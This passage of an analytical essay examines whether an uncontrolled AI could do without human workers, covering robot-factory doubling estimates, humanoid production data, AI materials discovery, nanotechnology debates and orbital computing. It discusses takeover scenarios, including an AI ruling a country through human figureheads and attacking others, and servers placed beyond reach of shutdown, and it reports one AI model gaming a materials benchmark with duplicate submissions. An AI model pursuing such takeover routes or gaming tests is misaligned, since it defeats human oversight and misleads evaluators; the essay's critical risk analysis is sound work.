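- Office workers whose jobs had disappeared would move into manual work, for another factor of about 2.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

This looks generous. The best firms are ahead partly because they hire the best workers, so the first two factors overlap. And twice as many workers will produce twice as much only if they have twice as many tools and machines, which people would first have to make. But even a threefold gain would be huge by historical standards, and it wouldn't require progress in robotics.

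An uncontrolled AI would produce more at this stage but would still depend on a very large workforce. Each worker would be easier to replace, because the AI would hold the expertise. Lee thinks a society of people with cameras and earpieces, following an AI's instructions, could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. He hopes people wouldn't tolerate it.

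### Two estimates of how fast factories could copy themselves

In Forethought's second stage, robots replace the human workers. A whole set of factories would copy itself, each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought measures the speed of this growth by how long the number of robots and other machines takes to double. A third stage would use atomic-scale machines.

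The world's robot population most recently took six years to double, with people doing much of the work. Forethought asks how long a doubling would take if AI could control today's machines as skillfully as people control their bodies.

One estimate treats American manufacturing as a single giant factory that makes more factories. In 2022 the sector used $5.4 trillion of physical capital, meaning buildings and machines, and added $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value consisted of new buildings and machines, the sector would need

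5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to produce a second copy of itself. Forethought prints both figures as billions, but that would mean output of about $200 a year per American factory worker, so they must be trillions. The ratio is the same either way.

Two problems with this calculation are that complex factories often take more than a year to build and that it ignores labor, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. Forethought expects the omission of labor to matter less than robots' ability to work all night. It then assumes that very capable AI managers would shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, from 2.1 years to between about six months and one year, and so concludes that it would be "roughly 1 year or less".

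Most of the improvement comes from that last factor, which nobody can measure yet. The calculation also leaves out wear and covers only manufacturing. A system that copied itself would also need a second set of mines, railways and power stations, which generally require more capital per dollar of output than factories do.

The other estimate begins with a humanoid robot that can do any physical job as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works day and night, which triples that, and it is twice as productive as the average worker, so it earns 40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000. Forethought puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000, within a range of $30,000 to $150,000. The robot therefore pays for itself in

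100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or about five months.

This is too fast, partly because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If the owner spreads that cost over ten years, the price of each year's robots includes a tenth of it. But if the robot population has to double in one year, it must also build a new set of factories in that year, so the factory share of a robot's cost rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling time, that share rises only fivefold, and a robot earns $480,000 in two years, almost five times its price, which roughly covers the higher cost.

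Factories would also have to be built much faster. A factory now takes one or two years to build, but doubling in five months would leave only weeks for construction. These corrections lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. If AI took over the engineering and management that people now do, it might halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the doubling time back to about one year.

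The agreement between the two results is less impressive than it seems, because both assume robots that can do all the work in question, and both reach one year only after adjustments by rough factors of 2 or more. Forethought's estimate also varies, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to a few years at the end of the appendix. Its best historical support is that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years while demand was high, but the growth in solar panels didn't require reproducing the glassworks, mines and ports that supplied their makers.

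### What the doubling time implies

Small differences in doubling time have large effects on growth. An industry that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in ten years. At the recent pace of six years per doubling, it grows by a factor of 2^(10/6), or about 3.

Forethought also expects the doublings to speed up, because producers learn as they produce. Economists describe this with an experience curve, which gives the number of times production must double before the cost halves. In the studies that Forethought collects, this number ranges from 1 to 10 for chemicals and from 2 to 10 for energy, and is about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are an exception, at 0.2. If robots cost half as much to make, the same effort makes twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

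Suppose the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings.

| Doublings completed | Years elapsed | Size compared with the start | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 year |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 months |
| 6 | 4.5 | 64 | 3 months |
| 9 | 5.25 | 512 | about 6 weeks |
| 12 | 5.63 | 4,096 | about 3 weeks |
| 30 | 5.99 | about 1 billion | under 9 hours |

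Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years. In the model, the robot population therefore becomes infinite after six years, or after ten if the growth rate doubles after every five doublings instead. No real industry can grow infinitely large, so some physical limit must make the model fail before then.

Forethought uses sunlight to estimate the limit on the number of robots. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of solar power reach the Earth. If 5 percent of that ran robots that used 100 watts each, as a human body does, it could support 10¹⁴ of them, or more than 12,000 for every person alive. Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so the number could grow by a factor of a billion, the last row of the table. They conclude that doubling times could fall to days or even hours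 before energy ran out. They find days or weeks believable because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

Other limits would probably matter more than sunlight, though. If each robot weighed 50 kilograms and consisted mostly of steel, 10¹⁴ of them would require about 2,600 years of world steel production at today's rate. Mines, furnaces and power lines would therefore have to expand as fast as the robot factories. Ordinary concrete needs about four weeks to reach its rated strength, which is longer than the doubling time would be after 12 doublings. Engineers could find substitutes for concrete, but growth can't go faster than the slowest input that has no substitute. Forethought acknowledges that a single type of physical capital with a worse experience curve could hold back everything else.

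The experience curves are also not very reliable at such speeds. They describe industries in which a doubling usually took years, so engineers had time to find problems before they built the next plant. AI engineers might think much faster, but they would still have to wait for a bearing to wear out to learn how long it lasts.

The first few rows of the table are the ones to take seriously. An eightfold expansion in three years would transform an economy without coming near any physical limit. Whether an AI needs people doesn't depend on the speed, however. Factories that copied themselves only every six years would be enough if they needed no human help.

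### Factories without humanoids

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects deep changes in manufacturing but thinks it is a mistake to picture them as crowds of humanoid robots building more humanoid robots. His *Toward deep automation* describes humanoids as costly, clumsy and slow, and gives the example of a single robotic hand that sold for €110,000 in 2022, including installation and training.

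His alternative already exists in mass production. Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots that each perform the whole sequence, or it could move the product along a line of 1,000 simple devices that each repeat a single motion. At equal speed, both would make the same number of products per hour. But if a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 100 × 10 = 1,000 times as much per dollar.

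Factories don't make everything this way, because somebody has to design all those special-purpose devices. Drexler expects AI to design them, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers to make the parts. His best evidence is a small case from China, where the makers of a chess-playing robot found that its arm would push the price up to about $40,000. They claimed that using AI in engineering and manufacturing brought the cost down to $1,000.

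This argument weakens the estimate based on a humanoid's wages, because most of the machines that matter would not be humanoids. It weakens the estimate based on factory capital much less, and if Drexler is right about costs, growth could even be faster than Forethought expects. Forethought agrees that humanoids would be mainly a starting point, useful because today's workplaces suit the human body.

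Drexler's account gives much less support to the idea that an AI could do without people. He says that assembling unique parts into new production lines is among the hardest tasks to automate and among the least important, because it happens rarely. He would leave such work to humans where necessary. That is sensible for a business, which can call in a technician on those rare occasions, but an AI that had lost human cooperation would still need the work done. Long lines of specialized devices are also worthwhile only when they make enormous numbers of the same thing, so a small group of AIs in hiding could hardly use them.

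### Hands, repairs and the last one percent

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about those leftover tasks. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that it happens within 20 years below 10 percent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Part of the disagreement is about whether today's robots have bad bodies or bad brains. Cotra leans toward brains, which she thinks were also the problem with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful, and factories could start mass-producing them at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force, and robots' touch sensors are far worse than those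 in human hands. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned that robots might get around this by combining several kinds of sensor, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for imperfect cameras.

Lee's argument about repairs seems stronger than his argument about hands. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out is useless to a business, however well it grips. He points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that worked well six years before the debate. At the time, he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects maintenance and thin profits are among the reasons.

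Forethought's arithmetic also depends on how long robots last. If a robot needs five months to earn the cost of its replacement, it has to last at least five months to keep the robot population from shrinking. If robots last only a week, building more factories won't stop the decline.

Even with durable robots, people would still have to do some tasks. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheap specialized machines and pay a person to do the rest, because that is usually more profitable than buying a humanoid robot. The remaining tasks are scattered across the world, in crawl spaces, on telephone poles and in mines. If a part breaks in a Chilean mine, someone has to be there. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might eventually be enough to fill the gaps around millions of robots, but Lee thinks the number would stay far higher.

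They also differ over knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on these tasks, since chip production can't keep up with demand and automation would help it expand. She also expects that AIs will learn well enough to work out the rest by trial and error.

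Her answer is persuasive for chip plants, where the money is, but less so for the thousands of suppliers upstream, where hardly anyone has a reason to collect training data. She is counting on general-purpose robots to cover those suppliers. Such robots don't exist yet, but that doesn't rule out their arriving within a few years, as general-purpose chatbots did.

An AI that has to manage alone needs 100 percent automation, but a country could become dangerous with 95 percent, because its citizens could do whatever the robots couldn't. Forethought worries that a country with a lead in AI and robotics could gain a decisive military advantage, and Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Governments could therefore have good reason to fear a rival's robot factories many years before those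 factories could free an AI from human workers.

### The robots that exist

Cotra and Lee both want to track how many humanoids manufacturers produce, and production is growing fast. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to the Vietnamese newspaper report *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (An ninh Thủ đô). At that rate, shipments double roughly every six months. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

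The gap is too large to come from rounding, and the counters may well define "humanoid" differently. They do agree that most of the robots come from China. Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of them, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 humanoid robots to 50,000, according to Liao (2026) in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. By November, China expected to make more than 100,000 that year, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in 14 days. Its robots are consumer products that start at about $3,000, and its total doubled that quickly mostly because the plant was new and the starting number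 was small.

Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion robots, while Smart Analytics Global expects manufacturers to ship about 60,000 in 2026. If output doubled every year from there, manufacturers would have made more than 100 million robots by the end of 2036, which is close to Cotra's date. The firm itself forecasts slower growth of about 70 percent a year, to 500,000 shipments in 2030. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million in 2039.

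Both calculations assume that no robot ever breaks. The number of working robots is yearly output multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. At 500,000 robots a year, the fleet would be 2.5 million if each lasted five years, but only about 10,000 if each lasted a week. Lee's argument therefore depends on how long robots last, which shipment figures, the most widely quoted numbers in robotics, don't measure.

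Shipment figures are also a poor measure of useful work. Industrial and commercial customers took more than 70 percent of shipments in early 2026, up from about 50 percent a year earlier, but relatively few robots were doing anything of economic value, according to An ninh Thủ đô. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September. Yet Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* includes warnings from people in the industry that mass production isn't the same as commercial success. The founder of Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, expects commercial services to adopt robots sooner than either households or factories, although factory work is what a self-copying industry would need most.

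The production trend fits Cotra's forecast better than Lee's, but the evidence on useful work still favors Lee. Lee has said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because engineers could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. By that standard, production in 2026 should have made him somewhat less confident in his forecast, and it would be stronger evidence against him if the robots were staying in use after their trial periods.

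### Automation without a rogue AI

Everything so far has involved an AI that wants to be free of people. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, describes how the economy could come to do without people even if no AI wanted that, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

Critch's story begins with software that helps managers make decisions. It works well, and companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them hand over more and more decisions to it. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing start to trade mainly with each other because they can close deals faster. They form what he calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the staff, who retire on generous terms.

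For a while everyone benefits from cheap goods. Regulators lose track of how the companies produce so much, and board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or only keep them content. Antitrust regulators look for harm to consumers and find none. By the time people see that production is destroying things they need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down.

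Critch tells several versions of the story. Engineers may lose their jobs before managers, or banks may automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever company automates next, so stopping one company or fixing one AI system changes little. In one version, governments find that they couldn't end the arrangement without a civil war. That would arguably meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, since regaining control would be extremely costly, even though no AI system had escaped.

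If the AI systems do what their owners tell them, it's hard to see why shareholders would let their companies use up the oxygen that they need too. Critch gives a partial answer in a 2024 essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He expects 1 to 10 percent of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, and to gain power as it proceeds. He bases his view of AI developers on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey. In the same essay he puts the chance of extinction through this gradual process at 50 percent, on top of 35 percent for losing control of one of the first highly capable AI systems, but he doesn't derive either number.

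A commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* argues that technology powerful enough to run an economy without people would also be powerful enough to kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, so people would probably die before a slow economic squeeze could kill them. This seems right as a criticism of the 50 percent figure, but it doesn't affect the first half of Critch's story, in which ordinary competition removes people from production, because that requires only that each step saves somebody money.

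Critch's scenario also changes who builds the self-sufficient industry. In the earlier scenarios, an AI has to hijack robots or acquire them against human resistance. In Critch's scenario, lawful companies buy and install the robots for ordinary reasons, so a working production system would already be in place if an AI later went wrong. Critch wants countries to protect industries that serve humans and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses keep an interest in human survival. But an automated hospital would still have human patients, so protecting these industries would keep people as customers without making their labor necessary.

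## New materials and atomic-scale manufacturing

If a robot's elbow motor wears out every week, the cause may be its materials as much as its design. Tougher bearings would keep it running longer, which would partly answer Lee's objection about repairs. People who worry about an uncontrolled AI make two claims about materials. The modest one is that better materials would relax limits on the chips, batteries, motors and radiators that an AI depends on. The strong one is that atomically precise manufacturing would let an AI build almost anything quickly from a small start. Better materials would improve existing industry, but atomically precise manufacturing could replace much of it, including the chip plants and scattered repair jobs that now make people necessary.

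### What better materials could do

A single poor material can hold back a whole industry. Most of the energy that an AI chip loses goes into moving data between processor and memory, according to *Material Discovery Bench*, a test of AI models published in 2026 by the start-up Discovered Materials. Stacking the memory on top of the processor would shorten the distance, but the stack overheats because its insulating layers conduct heat badly. The company thinks stacking would cut the energy per bit by a factor of 10 to 100 with an insulator that conducted heat better. It works on such materials itself, so the upper figure deserves some doubt.

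Other gains would be similar. Lighter batteries let a robot work longer between charges, stronger magnets allow smaller motors, and a radiator that conducts heat well can weigh less. These improvements would make growth cheaper but would not give an AI new abilities.

A robot finger joint that lasts ten years might do more to make an AI less dependent on human technicians than an alloy that stays hard inside a jet engine, although the alloy is a more obvious candidate for export controls.

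### From a predicted compound to a product

The search for a new material now often begins with a calculation. Researchers choose an arrangement of atoms and estimate its energy with density functional theory, a standard approximation of quantum mechanics. They compare the result with the best mixture of other compounds that the same atoms could form. If

energy of the compound − energy of the best alternative mixture < 0,

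the compound is stable on paper. Public databases such as the Materials Project each list on the order of 100,000 of these candidates.

The calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero, but the material is made in a furnace, where two similar metals may swap positions at random and produce a disordered compound. Heat favors disorder, and the margins of stability are small. One of the better candidates in a recent test was stable by 42 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, while the typical thermal energy at 1,000 °C is about 110 thousandths.

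After a new compound is predicted, someone has to make it, check its structure with X-rays and measure whether it does anything useful. Mass production then requires making tonnes of it at a tolerable price and consistent quality. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) puts the usual time from laboratory discovery to commercial product at 10 to 20 years. AI has sped up the calculations far more than the later steps. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, contrasts the millions of stable structures that AI had identified with the several hundred that laboratories had made.

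### The dispute over GNoME and A-Lab

Two announcements in November 2023 raised expectations for the field. Google DeepMind published GNoME, a database of up to 2.2 million predicted crystals, and a group at Berkeley presented A-Lab. In A-Lab, robots mix and heat powders, an algorithm analyzes the X-ray patterns, and the system changes the recipe after a failure. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

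Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reexamined A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that none of its compounds were new. In their view, about two thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the software had mistaken for new ordered ones. Most of the X-ray patterns did not support A-Lab's identifications, and chemists had already reported several of the compounds it identified correctly.

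The A-Lab team conceded part of the criticism. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that was in the training data and four whose diffraction patterns were inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57 targets. They still count partly disordered versions of a target as successes, which their critics would not. A-Lab is therefore decent evidence that robots can run furnace chemistry for two weeks, but poor evidence that they discovered any new materials. The *AI4X Roadmap* still gave A-Lab's original success rate of 71 percent as the figure for autonomous synthesis platforms in November 2025, more than a year after Leeman's critique.

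### Independent tests of predictions

The most useful check so far comes from physicists at the University of Florida who had no prediction system of their own to defend. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that three public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted each compound's elements together in an electric arc and examined the results with X-rays.

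| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, or another ordered structure of the same compound | 8 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several separate substances, without the predicted structure | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Chemists had already reported three of the eight successes. By a strict standard, the team found three new compounds. In two of them, five of every seven atoms are platinum, which makes them impractical for building robots.

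The databases often disagree. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one, 14 are stable in one database and unstable in another. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three checks that take little computation would have ruled out most of the failures. Eleven targets had a low predicted risk of disorder, a favorable energy in one of the databases, and a crystal structure that stayed stable in a simulation of its vibrations. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. This rule would be a large improvement if it held for other compounds, but the team derived it from the same 34 results it explains, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

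Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) had already tested a filter of this kind in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*. They trained a model to estimate whether a laboratory could make a given compound, and applied it to 4.4 million predicted structures. Using the model's scores and excluding expensive or toxic elements, they reduced these to about 500. A language model and human experts cut the list to 80, and the team tried to make 24. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles. Of the other 16, seven matched the prediction, though only one was a completely new compound. The experiments took three days, which is impressive, but one new compound from 24 attempts is a low yield after so much filtering.

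Generative models have had the same trouble with disorder. When Microsoft presented its model MatterGen in January 2025, it showcased one newly made compound, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) showed that the material was essentially a compound that chemists had described in 1971 and that was already in MatterGen's training data. The 1971 compound was also slightly stiffer.

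General-purpose AI models are closer to what an uncontrolled AI would be, and Discovered Materials tested seven of them on its chip insulator problem. Together they proposed more than 500 materials with suitable computed properties. Each proposal had to include a recipe, and graders using criteria from human experts judged only one recipe worth trying. The company had not yet made that material. The count of 500 may also be too high, because the models sometimes cheated. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing ever larger blocks of it. The company designed and ran the test, so the scores lack an outside check, but the gap between 500 proposals and one recipe worth trying is too wide to blame on harsh grading.

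### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories are better at improving a known kind of material than at finding a new compound. This is probably because each experiment on a known material gives a graded result, such as a slightly brighter or harder sample, which the software can use to choose how to adjust the recipe. A failed attempt at a new compound often produces only an unwanted mixture.

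A platform called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, people and software took turns steering a system called Polybot. The resulting polymer conducted charge 150 percent better than those from earlier methods, according to the University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs*. Another automated laboratory found six promising alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium in a few weeks. Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają sześć nowych stopów do druku 3D. Wymyślił im je komputer* (2026) reports that one of them kept its hardness at high temperature about 4.5 percent better than Inconel 625, a standard alloy for hot machinery. That improvement is good for a few weeks' work but too small to change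 what a turbine can do.

A room-temperature superconductor would change much more, because it would carry electricity without loss or elaborate cooling. SciTechDaily's *The Search for Room Temperature Superconductors Just Got a Huge AI Boost* describes two new superconductors that researchers picked with machine learning, checked with conventional calculations and then made at Rice University. They work only below about 0.81 and 0.95 degrees above absolute zero, according to Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026). The method found real superconductors, but they have to be kept too cold to be of use in a data center.

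People still do much of the work. AutoLabs, software that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot, needs an "expert in the loop", according to *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). A Japanese platform can heat, X-ray and stretch solid metal samples automatically, but an AI does not yet choose the heat treatment. *Automated platform accelerates research on metallic materials* (ACN Newswire, 2026) lists that as the next step. Solid metal is hard for robots to handle, which is one reason automation reached liquids and powders first.

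Testing is also slower than prediction. Radical AI claims that its laboratory makes and examines more than 25 alloys a day (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*). At 25 a day, testing the 4.4 million structures in Prein's starting pool would take about 480 years. A thousand such laboratories could do it in about six months, so an AI with a lot of money could pay for enough testing, but it would still have to get the successful materials into production.

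Rock-Torcivia also cites a market research firm's claims that AI could shorten the usual 10 to 20 years to one or two in some cases, and that researchers using AI discover 44 percent more materials. The 44 percent figure warrants caution because it also appeared in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a much-quoted paper by an MIT doctoral student, and MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data. Rock-Torcivia doesn't explain where the firm got the figure.

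On this evidence, AI helps researchers find modestly better materials sooner. An uncontrolled AI would benefit from that, as would everyone else, but only as quickly as the materials could be manufactured and tested in products.

### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler proposed placing atoms deliberately, rather than letting them arrange themselves as they do in a furnace. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build structures by guiding chemical reactions and could also build copies of themselves. His *Nanosystems* (1992) is more technical and works out how such a machine might operate.

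A tool tip carries a small reactive fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms, through a vacuum. A stiff arm presses the fragment against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it bonds. The arm withdraws, picks up another fragment and repeats the motion. Because there is no liquid around the tip, the fragment has nothing else to react with. Other machines join the finished pieces into larger ones in stages, until the product is big enough to see and use. Drexler estimated that a system weighing about a kilogram could produce roughly a kilogram of goods per hour.

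An AI would gain most from an atomic-scale manufacturing system that could make another one. If one kilogram of these devices doubled every hour, there would be 2³⁰ kilograms, or about a million tonnes, after 30 hours. Limits on power, raw material and heat removal would slow growth long before then, but a single working device could still grow into an industry without relying on today's mines and chip plants. An AI that had one would need far fewer people, and responders would have to find every device to be sure of stopping it.

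### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, became the best-known critic of the proposal. In a 2001 article in Scientific American he first explained why copying is essential to it. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. One machine that placed a billion atoms per second would need

6 × 10²³ ÷ 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds,

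or 19 million years, to assemble them. But if the machine itself consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in a second. After a minute there would be 10¹⁸ machines, and together they would finish the job in less than a millisecond.

Smalley thought no such machine could exist. He argued that to control a reaction, a machine must control all the atoms near the reaction site, which would take many fingers. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom would often bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

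Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. His tools would hold a reactive molecule at one end, and an ordinary chemical reaction would form the bond. As an example of assembly without such fingers, he pointed to the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins from a genetic code.

When Drexler and Smalley debated in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003, Smalley argued that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel, copper or a silicon chip. Machines that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had. Drexler answered that his proposal had never depended on enzymes or liquids, because a mechanical arm would bring molecules together in the right place. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the desired reaction, since the surrounding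 atoms also have to move in the right way.

Drexler's case was stronger in the argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's later point is harder to dismiss. Only some reactions will work when a machine pushes the molecules together, and the proposal needs enough reliable ones to build the machine itself. Neither man could settle by argument whether enough exist. A US National Academies committee reviewed the question in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet predict what range of reactions, speeds or error rates such systems would achieve.

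### What laboratories have done with single atoms

Researchers had moved individual atoms long before the debate. In 1989 Don Eigler at IBM used the needle of a scanning tunneling microscope to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The atoms lay on a metal surface cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero and did not bond to each other. In 2003 a group in Osaka came closer to Drexler's idea by using only the mechanical force of a needle to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place. In 2012 an Australian team built a working transistor around a single phosphorus atom it had positioned in silicon.

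These experiments show that a machine can make and break chosen bonds by position, at least on a few well-studied surfaces. The process is extremely slow and requires a room full of equipment, and the products are mostly flat patterns.

Chemistry in liquids has produced larger quantities. In 2013, chemists in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a molecular track, picking up building blocks in order and joining them like a crude ribosome. Vast numbers of these molecules worked at once, but each needed hours to add a block. Protein design has advanced furthest. Drexler suggested designed proteins as a starting point in 1981, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing them by computer. Drexler's judgment on this holds up well, though designed proteins still mostly work in water and don't build machinery out of diamond or metal.

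No laboratory has publicly shown a device that builds a complex three-dimensional object by positioning reactive molecules, or one that makes a substantial part of itself. The factory that would produce a kilogram per hour still exists only as a calculation.

A very capable AI could do the calculations better than people can, but it probably couldn't skip the experiments, because database predictions are often wrong about simple crystals. The comparison is imperfect, since many of those predictions failed when hot atoms mixed freely, which Drexler's arm is supposed to prevent. But the arm would be prone to other errors, such as its tip picking up the wrong fragment, and an AI would have to discover them on real equipment.

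### Flies, rats and the third stage of growth

In Davidson and Hadshar's forecast for Forethought, nanotechnology is the last stage of an industrial explosion, after AI-directed workers and robot factories. They reason that ordinary factories will eventually reach a limit on how fast anyone can build large objects. Smaller objects are quicker to build because they have more surface for their volume, so they can take in more material relative to their weight. Manufacturers would therefore keep shrinking their machines until they worked at the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might instead develop advanced nanotechnology before any industrial explosion, which would make growth faster from the start.

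A rough calculation based on size supports their comparison of fruit flies, whose populations double in days, with rats, whose populations take about six weeks. A rat weighs around 300,000 times as much as a fly, so it is about 67 times as large in each dimension. If surface area relative to volume were all that mattered, flies would double 67 times as fast as rats, in about 15 hours. They take days, so being small helps, but less than this predicts.

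The comparison is a weaker guide to machines. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already turned into proteins, fats and sugars, whereas a population of machines would also have to produce its own inputs. Duckweed partly answers this objection, since it can double in about two days on sunlight, air and dissolved minerals. But it makes only more duckweed, and Forethought is interested in replicators that can rebuild a modern economy. It concedes that fruit flies may be too limited for that. It suggests that the machines might have something like instincts for when to stop copying themselves and start building more complex equipment, or might take instructions from an AI. No animal offers a precedent for that switch. Biology also builds in water from a narrow range of materials, which was Smalley's complaint.

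Products with smaller parts aren't reliably faster to make. An advanced chip has some of the finest parts of any mass-produced object, and it takes about three months to fabricate. Living cells are quick because huge numbers of molecular machines work in them at once. Complex matter, brains included, can double in days, as it does in some animals, but that doesn't mean anyone can make a general-purpose factory do the same.

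### Takeover without nanotechnology

Some well-known accounts of AI catastrophe depend on nanotechnology. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made popular, a superintelligent AI designs proteins, orders the matching DNA from a laboratory and uses the results to build microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, writes that nanotechnology would let the AI in such scenarios work in secret, strike everywhere at once, build quickly and manage without people afterward. It would also give the AI a better substitute for computer chips.

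Many readers think nanotechnology and superintelligence are each unlikely, and the combination even less likely, so Turchin describes a scenario with neither. In it, an AI takes control of one country through human figureheads, has robots build more robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world with existing kinds of weapons. Like Cotra, he thinks an AI could rule while people still did its physical work. It would need machines to do all the work only if it wanted to exist without humans, and ordinary robots would be enough for that.

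This seems right, so the danger would remain even if Smalley's objections were correct, but it would no longer be fast or secret. Turchin thinks the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy and would be most vulnerable to attack while it was growing. He admits that hiding it would be hard. He names chip fabs as the main difficulty and guesses that construction might take about a year. That is optimistic, given how long fabs take to build, and the AI would also need lithography machines from ASML.

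## Cheap rockets and computing in orbit

An AI that couldn't hide its machines might still be hard to stop if people couldn't reach them. Several companies plan to build orbital data centers, which are satellites that carry AI chips and run them on solar power. Their reasons are commercial, but technicians and police would also be unable to get to the processors to unplug them. The number of processors in orbit will depend mostly on the price of a rocket launch.

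### How an orbital data center works

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so it is in sunlight almost all the time. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. A good site on the ground gets around 1,000 at noon but, because of nights and clouds, averages only about 30 percent of that. The most detailed public cost model, Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), assumes that panels in orbit work at 95 percent of capacity. The same panel therefore produces

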